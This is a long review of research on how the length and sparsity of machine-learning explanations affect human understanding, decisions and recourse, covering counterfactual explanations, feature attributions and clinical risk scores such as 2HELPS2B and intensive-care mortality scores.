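In another experiment, Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. People preferred rules with a higher percentage of correct predictions but ignored the number of films. In one pair, the short rule was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer rule for 53% of 55 films. The extra percentage point means almost nothing with so few films. Longer rules often cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so people may trust them because of a high percentage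 that is based on too few cases.

Length can have a similar effect in ordinary prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations of three different lengths from language models. Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers varied the amount of text, not the number of variables or rules, but the result is a good reason to be careful with studies that measure only confidence or acceptance. A short explanation might do badly in such a study because it did not persuade people of something false.

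### What short explanations leave out

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, distinguished two ways of simplifying an explanation. Designers can leave out parts of the system, which makes the explanation less complete. They can also describe a part as simpler than it is, which makes the explanation less sound.

The researchers' system recommended songs in two stages. It first found 15 people with similar taste and took their favourite artists, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. The researchers gave 17 people explanations on paper and asked them why the system had chosen each song. The least complete version showed only five of the 15 similar listeners and left out the overview of how the system worked. The least sound version replaced the 100 trees with a question about one input variable, such as loudness.

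Three of the four best scores for understanding came from people who received the fullest and most accurate explanation. Most people who received the medium version, which the researchers had expected to give the best balance, scored near the bottom. People who received an accurate but incomplete explanation also had some of the worst scores. People with the one-variable explanation did better because they still had the overview, but they trusted their explanation the least. One of them could not understand why the explanation "keeps going back to" loudness and never mentioned energy, which was a fair objection because the real system used several variables.

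With only four or five people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The interviews are more useful because they show what people imagined when the explanation did not answer a question. Every participant at some point thought the system used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a full list of its variables. Someone who wants better recommendations needs to know which information the system uses, and a shorter explanation would probably leave more room for wrong guesses.

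Conversely, a short explanation can hide a variable that the model uses. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports experiments with feature attributions, some of which were sparse. One task was to check whether a model used a forbidden variable called "glow". One participant did not trust the sparse explanation because it gave glow a score of zero even in examples where the model had broken the rule against using it. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to contest a decision. In another task, participants had to predict what the model would do if an input changed. Only the best performers did as well with sparse explanations as the researchers had expected.

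Under time pressure, people did better with sparse attributions than with the attributions that matched the model most closely. The right length for an explanation may therefore depend on whether people need a quick answer or have to find a fault.

The effect of detail may also depend on how people receive it. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes an experiment with a tool that recommends real estate. Thirty-two people read either a summary or a detailed account of the tool's training data, then wrote a critique of the tool. Some received all the information at once, while others opened it step by step. People preferred the summaries, but the best critiques came from those who read the detailed account in steps, and they reported about as much mental effort as people who read a summary. When people saw the detailed account all at once, it was not consistently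 better than a summary.

Each group had only about eight people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. But writing a critique is closer to contesting a decision than rating an explanation is, and here the two measures favoured different designs. A study that measured only preference would have favoured the summary. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), for example, compares explanations of a meeting schedule that mention two people's preferences with others that mention three or four. Its main questions were which explanation was easier to understand and which one people would pass on. The answers could not show whether the shorter explanation would help anyone get a better meeting time.

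### Lay participants and low stakes

Most of these participants were online workers who knew little about machine learning and had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid them a flat fee, however carefully they made their estimates. People with more at stake, such as apartment buyers, would probably have noticed the three bathrooms.

Screening may also have hidden some of the harm from long explanations. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of their recruits, mainly for failing the practice questions. They wanted to remove people who were rushing, but they may also have removed people who found the rules too difficult. Those people might have benefited most from a shorter rule set, so the finding of no effect on accuracy applies only to people who could already do the task.

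The tasks were also small. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that studies often treat a dataset with four variables as low complexity and one with twelve as high, while medical datasets can have hundreds. According to the survey, people rely more on AI advice as the number of variables grows, to reduce their mental effort. A doctor with a complicated case might therefore accept a model's prediction more readily than someone pricing an apartment, no matter how short the explanation is.

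Experts may also want different explanations than other people do. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short. The doctors preferred a display that gave a weight to every variable and separated the evidence for and against a diagnosis. In a 2011 study, 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject (employment) and smaller models easier when they did not (contact lenses). Both studies recorded opinions, so they cannot show whether the doctors would have made better diagnoses with the longer display.

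Participants in these experiments could predict, correct or criticise a model's output, but they could not act on an explanation in a real situation, such as reapplying for a loan or treating a patient, and see whether it worked. The experiments can therefore show that a short explanation saves time or makes a model easier to simulate, but not that it leads to recourse or a better outcome.

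## Studies of counterfactual and other explanation formats

Counterfactual explanations are closer to advice than lists of weights are. Researchers have published at least a hundred methods for generating them. They generally agree that a good counterfactual explanation changes few input variables, but they have rarely checked this with the people who read the explanations.

### Number, size and realism of the changes

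Many different changes can reverse a prediction, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, write out the rule that Wachter and colleagues proposed, which is to find the alternative case c that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(h(c), y) + d(x, c)

Here x is the person's actual case, h is the model and y is the desired prediction. L is a penalty that grows as the model's prediction for c moves away from y, and d is the distance between c and x.

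The number of changes in a counterfactual explanation depends on how the designer measures distance. Suppose an applicant needs five more points for a loan. Each extra £5,000 of income adds two points, and each extra £5,000 of savings adds one. The applicant could qualify by earning £12,500 more, or by earning £10,000 more and saving £5,000 more. Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes. If £5,000 counts as one unit, the total is 2.5 for income alone and 3 for the combination, so their method selects the single change. If the designer squares each change before adding, the totals are 6.25 and 5, and the method selects the combination. The easier option for the applicant depends on their job and expenses, which neither formula includes.

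Some methods also remove changes at the end. They restore the altered values towards the originals for as long as the prediction stays reversed.

A small change can still be unrealistic. In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) point out that describing a house as having 2.312 rooms is meaningless, even though that is very close to two. They also show two counterfactuals for a recording of brain activity. One is a real recording at a distance of 38.3 from the original. The other is an artificial recording that changes less of the signal and is at a distance of 3.9, but it contains a spike unlike anything in the data.

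Förster, Hühn and colleagues, in *Capturing Users’ Reality*, therefore add a term for realism. Their method minimises

α × T_density(x′) + μ × T_distance(x′, x), subject to f(x′) = y′

where x′ is the alternative case, f is the model and y′ is the desired prediction. The density term is low when cases like x′ are common in the data, which should rule out, for example, a teenager with ten years of full-time work. The distance term covers both the size and the number of changes. The designer sets α and μ to decide how much each term matters. In the loan example, if hardly anyone with a high income has so little saved, a large α will favour the combination over the single change. The condition at the end guarantees that the current model would give x′ the desired prediction.

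A common profile may still be out of reach for a particular person. Ferrario and Loi call an explanation feasible if it is consistent with how the variables affect one another. Advice to get a master's degree without getting older is therefore not feasible. They also note that earning $10,000 more may be fairly easy for someone affluent and very hard for someone on a low income, although the number of changes is the same for both.

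### One change or several

Keane and colleagues surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and found that most researchers did not commit to a best number of changes. The few who did proposed anything from one or two changes to between 8 and 30. Only 21% of the methods had been tested with users, and only seven papers compared methods in user tests. The experiments that found counterfactual explanations useful in general all used a single change, so they could not show whether two would have worked better.

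A group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests. Keane and colleagues report that the group varied the typical number of changes over several studies, and that people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. In one of these studies, *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020), 164 people evaluated explanations from several methods. Concreteness, coherence and relevance mattered most. Explanations from different methods probably differ in these qualities as well as in length, so the higher ratings may not be due to the extra changes.

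This is still the best evidence on the number of changes, and it goes against the usual preference for a single change. Keane and colleagues nevertheless suggest that researchers settle on a low number, partly because a strict standard makes methods easier to tell apart. Such a standard would help researchers rank algorithms, but that is no reason to expect readers to benefit.

### Feasibility, trust and complexity

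Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, looked for the qualities that make people satisfied with an explanation. Their data came from 206 people who each rated 30 counterfactual explanations. The researchers excluded ten people who failed several quality checks. Participants rated their overall satisfaction and six qualities from 1 to 6, and complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal.

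A linear regression using all seven qualities explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction:

| Quality | Change in satisfaction for each extra point |
|---|---|
| Trust | 0.36 |
| Feasibility | 0.36 |
| Completeness | 0.17 |
| Complexity | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.07 |
| Fairness | 0.02 |
| Understandability | −0.07 |

Feasibility meant that the changes were realistic and possible to carry out, and trust meant believing that they would produce the desired outcome. Domnich and colleagues write that complexity appears independent of the other qualities, and they conclude that more detail does not necessarily make people less satisfied.

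Complexity could still affect satisfaction despite the weak linear relation, because the best complexity score is in the middle of the scale. Suppose people's satisfaction is 2 when an explanation is much too simple, 5 when it is right and 2 when it is much too complex. The best straight line through these points is flat, even though complexity completely determines satisfaction. The real ratings had a similar shape. Satisfied people mostly gave complexity scores near zero, while dissatisfied people more often gave scores at either end. The small but statistically significant coefficient of 0.08 suggests only that people minded excess complexity slightly less than excess simplicity.

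A better test would use the distance from zero as the predictor. The researchers did not report one, but they tried decision trees and random forests, which can represent a peak in the middle. On explanations not used in training, the random forest did no better than the linear model, and the single tree did worse. Complexity therefore seems to add little once the other six ratings are known. But those ratings may already include much of its effect, since someone who finds an explanation too simple will probably also call it incomplete.

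The complexity score also reflects participants' judgments about fit rather than the number of changes. Some participants rated nearly every explanation as complex, while others found the same explanations simpler, so a designer could not use these scores to choose a number of changes that would suit everyone.

People may also prefer longer explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Domnich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes, even when the added causes were not true. A preference for two or three changes over one could partly reflect the same tendency.

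One of the 30 explanations concerns a 31-year-old woman who finished high school, works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. According to the explanation, she must get a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. That is a single change, but it would take years. The wording also equates a change in the prediction with a change in salary, so participants who rated their trust in the explanation had to guess whether a degree would raise her pay.

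Feasibility is the rating closest to actionability, and its strong link with satisfaction suggests that people care about it. However, participants judged what an imaginary person could do. The same participants also gave all eight ratings, so a good general impression of an explanation could have raised several at once.

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, asked 167 people to rate a selection from 85 counterfactual explanations of predictions about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They also calculated seven measures for each explanation, including the number of changes, their total size and the distance to the nearest real cases. The measures' correlations with people's ratings were generally weak and differed between datasets. Combining the measures did not reliably improve predictions of the ratings.

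This is evidence against using the number of changes as a stand-in for user ratings, but there are reasons not to treat it as proof that the number doesn't matter:

- Each dataset supplied only 25 or 30 explanations, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.
- The explanations had similar average ratings, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale, which left little variation to predict.
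- The researchers used rank correlations, which can miss a preference for a middle number just as a straight line can.

*An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues, 2024) compared feature attributions with simpler and more complex counterfactuals and reported a "sweet spot" of complexity.

The method in the 2026 study also found a valid counterfactual for fewer than half of the test cases in each dataset. An average over the successful explanations excludes the people for whom the method found none, who would get no advice.

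### Decisions with different formats

Experiments that compare subtypes of explanation are still rare, as Röber, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, note. One that measured both decisions and ratings is Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. Their 288 participants, most of whom knew little about lending, practised on eight loan requests and then accepted or rejected eight more, with a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no help and another saw an AI prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy. Four more groups saw this information together with one of these explanations:

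- three similar applications
- SHAP scores for the input variables
- an if-then rule
- three counterfactual versions of the application

The researchers deliberately chose requests on which the AI was often wrong, so three of its eight predictions in the main session were mistakes. They expected SHAP scores to produce the most accurate decisions, but no format made a significant difference at their preset threshold of p < 0.01 (p = 0.035 for SHAP and 0.015 for the counterfactuals).

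In a follow-up analysis that separated the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes, counterfactuals did improve accuracy (p = 0.0015). If the coefficients have their usual meaning, almost all of this gain came from the three loan requests that the AI got wrong. With counterfactuals, the odds of a correct decision were about 2.4 times as high on those three requests and nearly unchanged on the other five. That would be valuable, because it means people overrode the AI when they should have. But Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis, and three requests are too few to rely on.

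Participants also rated the counterfactual explanations as harder to understand than the SHAP scores. Each counterfactual display contained three altered applications, so there was more to read. One participant said that the explanation included many changes, but that going through them helped to show which attributes mattered. The counterfactual format was the only one that showed some sign of improving decisions in the follow-up analysis, and a designer who chose a format by these ratings would have rejected it.

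Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among participants who saw explanations, those with low and high scores did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how difficult they found the task. Both groups said the details of the application mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

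Explanations in ordinary prose did not improve decisions either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people, who predicted either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03).

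An exploratory analysis found that reliance on the AI's wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on its correct ones. More reliance could have improved accuracy if people had followed only the correct predictions more often. The three kinds of explanation were similar in length, so the experiment does not compare short explanations with long ones. But people given no explanation at all were less likely to defer to the AI, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

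Many people may hardly read an AI's explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some saw no explanation. The others saw how much each input variable had contributed to the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

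The three explanations contained the same information, but compared with no explanation, highlighting increased decision time by a factor of 1.9, the bar chart by 3.2 and the text by 4.0. All three would be equally sparse if measured by the number of input variables.

In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling people which answer to choose, and 87% of participants missed it. This was a hard test because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with the participant's first choice. People generally spent about twice as long on the AI's advice when it disagreed with them.

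In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards, and people who took only a few seconds did no worse than those who took longer. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so the improvement may have come mainly from the AI's answer. Participants could do well without reading closely because the AI was right more often than they were. People who need to find out what to change cannot rely on the prediction in this way.

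### What each task needs

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* describes an attempt to find which kind of explanation suits each task before testing it on people. The researchers created four kinds of feature attribution for the same models. The first was as faithful as possible, which here meant it reproduced the model's output for similar inputs. The second was sparse, with many scores set to zero. The third was robust, so it stayed nearly the same when the input changed slightly. The fourth was both sparse and robust.

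The researchers first simulated users with small decision trees, each trained on ten examples. To imitate people with little time, some of the simulated users could combine only the two input variables with the largest scores. They then gave the most promising combinations of task and explanation to 156 people, who judged the health of imaginary aliens.

| Task | Best in simulation | Result among all real participants |
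|---|---|---|
| Check whether the model used a forbidden variable | Faithful | Faithful beat the other three |
| Predict the direction of a change in output | Robust | Robust beat sparse but not clearly the other two |
| Predict the output | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-robust |
| Predict the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

The forbidden variable, "glow", received misleading zeros because the model often depended on it only slightly, and a sparse attribution could drop such a small contribution.

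Predicting the effect of a change is the task closest to recourse. In this task, the model's output followed an overall trend with small ripples, so at some points a slight increase in an input lowered the output even though a larger increase would raise it. A faithful attribution described the ripple, while a robust one described the trend, which is what someone planning a substantial change needs to know. An explanation can therefore be accurate about tiny changes but have poor counterfactual fidelity for the changes people want to make. The participants' comments complicate this result, because some who were given robust attributions did well by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the examples.

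Under time pressure, sparse attributions showed an advantage only among the better-performing half of each group. The researchers argue that these participants had worked out how to use the explanations. But selecting people by their scores also excludes those the explanations failed to help, and the median group size was only ten before the split.

This test also favoured low complexity. To predict the output, participants had to multiply each input by its score and add the results, so every zero saved them some arithmetic. The researchers had also designed the model so that an attribution could be faithful with nonzero scores for very few variables in each case. If the model had used many variables in each case, a sparse attribution would have saved the same arithmetic but probably led to more wrong answers.

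## Sparse risk scores in hospitals

Outside such experiments, hospital staff use scoring systems every day to make decisions about patients. A well-documented example is 2HELPS2B, a seizure score built with RiskSLIM, the algorithm that penalizes every line of a score. Researchers have tested it on new patients and reported what happened when hospitals adopted it.

### From brain recordings to hours of monitoring

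An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Many critically ill patients have seizures with no outward signs, which doctors can find only by recording for hours or days. Hospitals have a limited number of machines and people who can read the recordings, so they have to decide how long to monitor each patient.

The score comes from *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (Struck, Ustun and colleagues, 2017), which used 5,427 recordings from 4,772 patients at three US hospitals. RiskSLIM kept six input variables, five from the recording and one from the patient's history:

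| Input variable | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than two cycles a second (2 Hz) | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| A repeating pattern on one side of the brain, or on each side independently | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, or a recent event that looked like one | 1 |
| A very short rhythmic burst that may itself be a seizure | 2 |

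The predicted risk of a seizure is under 5% for a patient with no points, 12% for one point, 27% for two, 50% for three and over 95% for six or seven. The AUC, which measures how well the score ranks patients, is 0.819. The average calibration error is 2.7%, which Aaron Struck, who led the work, explained to The Hospitalist as the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of patients in each risk group who had seizures. Calibration matters more than ranking here, because doctors act on the size of the risk.

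Suppose a patient has bleeding in the brain, and their right arm twitched rhythmically before the recording began. The twitching may have been a seizure, so it adds one point. During the first hour of EEG, sharp waves repeat once a second on one side of the brain, which adds another. This pattern is too slow for the 2 Hz point, and nothing else on the list appears. The total is two, so the predicted risk is 27% and the doctors should monitor the patient for at least 24 hours. If the EEG had been clear, the total would have been one, and 12 hours would have been enough. If the arm had not twitched either, the doctors could have stopped monitoring after the first hour.

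These durations come from *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk* (Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, 2020), which tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six hospitals. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error was 4.0%, neither significantly different from the original results. The score's clearest error was predicting seizures in 27% of patients with two points, when 34% had them in both the old and new data. This error doesn't change the decision, because everyone with two or more points should get at least 24 hours.

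For this test, the researchers calculated the score from the whole recording, which a doctor deciding when to stop does not yet have. They therefore calculated it again from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure, and the calibration error was 4.2%. For 1,253 patients at two of the hospitals, they also knew exactly when any first seizure began. This let them work out how the remaining risk over 72 hours fell with each hour that passed without a seizure. They recommended stopping once that risk was below 5%, and rounded up to durations that hospitals commonly use:

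| Points after first hour | Share of patients | Risk of a later seizure | Recommended monitoring | Monitoring needed for a risk below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.3 hours |
| 1 | 40% | 12.0% | 12 hours | 29 hours |
| 2 or more | 21% | 26.6% | at least 24 hours | 30.3 hours |

People have to choose the 5% limit, because no score can determine it. With a limit of 2%, a patient with one point would need 29 hours of monitoring instead of 12. With the 5% limit, about 31 of every 1,000 patients with no points would have a seizure after doctors had taken the machine away. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed seizure does and on who else needs the machine.

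Doctors use the score to choose an action, but they do not try to change its six variables. They cannot undo an earlier seizure. A sedative might clear a pattern from the recording and lower the score, but the risk could return when the drug wore off. Struck and colleagues advise doctors to use as little sedation as possible during the first hour so that the recording is representative.

All the patients in the validation study had at least 12 hours of EEG because a doctor thought they needed it. The risks may be different for patients who would not normally have an EEG, and they do not apply to patients who have had a cardiac arrest, because the researchers excluded them.

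### What changed when hospitals adopted the score

Two studies from 2025 report what happened when hospitals began using 2HELPS2B. In *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*, Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe a project at the three campuses of the University of Texas Medical Branch. In January 2025, they added a template to the electronic medical record. EEG specialists used it to report each patient's score, seizure risk and recommended hours of monitoring.

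The researchers compared the following four months with the two months before. They reported that monitoring of low-risk patients fell by 22.5%, short of their target of 30%. Their averages for each score were as follows:

| Points | Recommended | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours (14 patients) | 16.4 hours (16 patients) |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours (22 patients) | 22 hours (47 patients) |
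| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours (9 patients) | 26 hours (38 patients) |

The 22.5% figure matches the fall from 28 hours in December to 21.7 in February, the months with the most monitoring before the change and the least after it. Across all patients in the table, average monitoring fell from 26.6 hours to 22.6, or 15%. This slightly understates the reduction, because the later group included a smaller share of patients with no points, who need the least monitoring. Among patients with the same score, monitoring fell by about 20%.

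Valaparla and colleagues also counted patients with two points as "low risk", although the validation study had placed patients with that score in its high-risk group.

Doctors still monitored patients who scored zero for an average of 16 hours, although the recommendation was one hour. Some of the longest recordings were of patients who had survived a cardiac arrest. Their doctors may have been using EEG to judge the chance of recovery, which 2HELPS2B does not predict. Other doctors continued monitoring because the patient was heavily sedated. These are sensible reasons to depart from the score, and they depend on information outside its six variables.

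A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of a score from other changes made at the same time. The Texas team also lectured the EEG specialists and sent them reminders, and staff may have shortened monitoring because they knew the hours were being tracked. Two months of earlier data is not enough to show what would have happened without the project.

Seizure counts are even harder to interpret, because shorter monitoring gives doctors fewer chances to detect a seizure. A hospital that stops monitoring earlier could miss more seizures without recording an increase. Valaparla and colleagues checked the patients' charts and found no later seizures, but acknowledge that a seizure without outward signs could have gone unnoticed.

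After the change, all 18 adults who had a seizure scored above two. The score predicted about 16 seizures among the 101 adults who scored two or lower, but none of them had one. The Texas patients may have been less ill than those in the earlier studies, since many were on general wards. Some specialists may also have already seen a seizure when they worked out the score. In either case, the result is weak evidence that stopping early is safe.

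The other 2025 study, from the University of North Carolina, aimed to find out whether the score can determine how long monitoring is necessary, according to UNC School of Medicine. Clio Rubinos, the neurologist who oversaw it, gives the main results in VJNeurology's *The 2HELPS2B score* (2025). The intensive-care doctor and the EEG specialist discussed each patient's score once a day. Monitoring became shorter for patients with no points and did not change for the others. The proportion of patients with seizures did not differ significantly.

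*Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU* (Whalen, Aseem and colleagues, 2022), an early report on what appears to be the same project, shows how little can be concluded from a non-significant difference. It included 235 patients, 134 of whom had no points. At a risk of about 3%, only about four of those 134 would be expected to have a seizure, before and after the change combined. With so few, even a doubling of missed seizures would be almost impossible to detect. Among high-risk patients, monitoring became shorter and the seizure detection rate fell markedly. That group was too small for firm conclusions, but missed seizures would produce the same pattern.

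It is also unclear how much patients gain from longer monitoring. The review *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial that randomly assigned 364 patients to 30 to 48 hours of EEG or to two 20-minute recordings. Doctors detected more seizure activity with the longer recordings, but about the same number of patients in each group had died six months later. A trial of this size could miss a modest difference in deaths. Still, given this result, an unchanged detection rate would not show whether patients were better or worse off.

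The benefit to other patients is easier to see. Rubinos describes a colleague in Mexico City whose hospital has only one monitoring machine. Guidelines recommend 24 to 48 hours of monitoring, but when a patient scores zero, this doctor can move the machine to the next person, so the score is clearly actionable for this doctor.

The step may not depend on the score being short. Doctors in Texas received a report with a risk and a number of hours, and a longer model with the same calibration could have supplied both. Having only six variables does make the score easy to check and to calculate without software. Valaparla and colleagues also found it useful as a common language between EEG specialists and doctors with little EEG training. But neither hospital compared the score with a longer model, so these studies cannot show how much global sparsity contributed.

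### Intensive-care scores with ten variables or 142

Researchers have made that comparison for accuracy, using scores that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced GroupFasterRisk, a version of FasterRisk that lets a designer limit the number of input variables as well as the number of lines.

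The researchers built their scores on about 30,000 patients from a database called MIMIC-III and tested them on patients from other hospitals. They compared them with three established scores, OASIS, SAPS II and APACHE IVa:

| Score | Input variables | Numbers in the model | AUC at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 10 | 47 | 0.805 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 34 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 50 | 0.859 |
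| SAPS II | 17 | 58 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 80 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | at least 142 | 0.873 |

Going from 10 variables to 15 raised the AUC by 0.015, while the next 25 variables added only 0.005. APACHE IVa ranked patients best, but it was only slightly better than the 15-variable score and needed much more data. Zhu and colleagues could not calculate APACHE IVa for the MIMIC-III patients because the database lacked the admission diagnoses it requires. Needing less data is a real advantage of global sparsity, since doctors cannot use a score when they lack the data for it.

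The sparse scores also predicted the risk of death more accurately than APACHE IVa. Among both women and men, the number of deaths was within about 3% of what the 10-variable GroupFasterRisk score predicted. APACHE IVa predicted roughly a quarter more deaths than occurred, and SAPS II predicted almost twice as many as occurred. Part of the gap may be because APACHE IVa and SAPS II are older, and hospitals have probably become better at keeping these patients alive since they appeared. Inaccurate risks matter when doctors act whenever the risk passes a fixed level, because even a score that ranks patients well can then lead to the wrong decision.

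The most accurate models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison on MIMIC-III were random forests, which combine many decision trees. They contained about a million numbers, compared with at most 82 for GroupFasterRisk. A model with very few input variables can also be impossible to follow. In *OASIS +*, EL-Manzalawy, Abbas and colleagues (2021) trained an ensemble of 200 decision trees on the ten variables that doctors add up by hand for OASIS. The AUC rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and it reached 0.87 with 60 or more variables. These figures come from a different selection of MIMIC-III patients, so they do not show whether the trees would beat GroupFasterRisk.

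OASIS and OASIS+ are equally sparse when measured by input variables, since both use the same ten. But a nurse can work out an OASIS score with a table and a pencil, while OASIS+ needs a computer. The two models also differ in which variables matter most. OASIS gives its largest penalties for deep unconsciousness, very slow breathing and very low urine output. The most important variables overall in OASIS+ are elective surgery, ventilator use and urine output.

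EL-Manzalawy and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge predictive models as they judge drugs. If patients do better in a randomised trial when doctors can see a model's predictions, hospitals should use the model even if nobody understands it. Doctors already prescribe beta blockers for heart failure without fully knowing why the drugs prolong life. This is a strong argument for measuring the benefit of any model directly, including that of sparse scores. Zhu and colleagues show that short scores can predict deaths well, but not that doctors who use them save more patients.

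Researchers continue to develop scores of this kind for hospitals. Mahesh, Du and colleagues used FasterRisk and data on 20,914 patients to build a score that predicts death within 90 days of receiving an implanted heart pump (*Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality*, 2026). The score adds up points for seven variables known before the operation. Totals range from 0 to 12, corresponding to predicted risks from 3.6% to 75%. The AUC on patients held back for testing was 0.67, which means that if you pair a patient who died within 90 days with one who didn't, the score ranks them in the wrong order about one time in three. Nobody has yet tested the score on an independent group of patients.

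Mahesh and colleagues suggest using the score to counsel patients and plan operations, but they do not recommend a specific action for any total. A patient who learns that the risk of dying within 90 days is 30% with the pump also needs to know the risk without it, which the score does not predict. 2HELPS2B is easier to act on because each score comes with a recommended number of hours of EEG monitoring.

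### Predictors mistaken for causes

OASIS adds nine points if a patient is on a ventilator. Its formula converts x points into a risk of death of 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.1275x − 6.1746))). A patient with 39 points, including nine for the ventilator, has a predicted risk of 23%. Without the nine points, it would be 9%. Switching off the ventilator would therefore cut the predicted risk by more than half, but it might kill the patient. Doctors use ventilators because patients are very ill, and the points reflect that illness.

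Nobody working in intensive care would make this mistake, but less obvious versions of it are common. The heart-pump score adds points when surgeons perform another heart operation at the same time as the implant. Mahesh and colleagues matched patients who had the extra operation with patients who did not, and the death rate in the first 90 days was still 61% higher among those who had it. But they matched patients only on age and sex. Surgeons presumably repaired a valve because it was diseased, so we can't tell from this figure whether leaving the valve alone would have been safer.

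Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction or causality*, examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and found prediction and causation confused, in both directions, in 46 of them (26%). In 25 of the 127 studies with a causal question, researchers chose which variables to adjust for by how well they predicted the outcome. An analyst who does this can fail to adjust for a variable that distorts the comparison, or can remove part of the effect being studied.

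Of the 47 prediction studies, 14 interpreted the predictors as causes. Many of these recommended changing the predictors that people could change, to improve the patient's outlook. Researchers who built one dementia risk score concluded that a high body mass index protects against dementia. But people may lose weight in the years before a diagnosis, which would make heavier people look safer even if the extra weight didn't protect them. Ramspek and colleagues warn that readers could conclude that obesity is healthy.

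The problem was even more common in a narrower set of studies. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, reviewed 40 studies of drug-resistant tuberculosis that included HIV as a variable and found that 32 (80%) confused prediction with causality. Thirty of the studies had a predictive question or used a predictive method, and 19 of those proposed changing the predictors. The reviews used somewhat different criteria, so the difference between 26% and 80% does not show that tuberculosis researchers make this mistake three times as often.

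Such advice can do damage outside the field. Romo and colleagues describe how people misread predictive studies as evidence that smoking protects against Covid infection. The mistake led to unproductive research on nicotine and may have encouraged people to smoke.

Neither review compared short models with long ones, so they cannot show that sparsity makes the mistake more likely. But many of the studies, like RiskSLIM, kept a variable only if it helped to predict the outcome. This can discard a cause and keep something that merely accompanies the outcome, as in the earlier example of the treatment and the blood marker. The reader then sees a short table of "risk factors", some of which a patient could change, with no warning that changing them may not help.

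### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known medical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another method learned readable rules from the same data, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of death.

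Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the prediction of low risk to send these patients home, it would have taken away that treatment.

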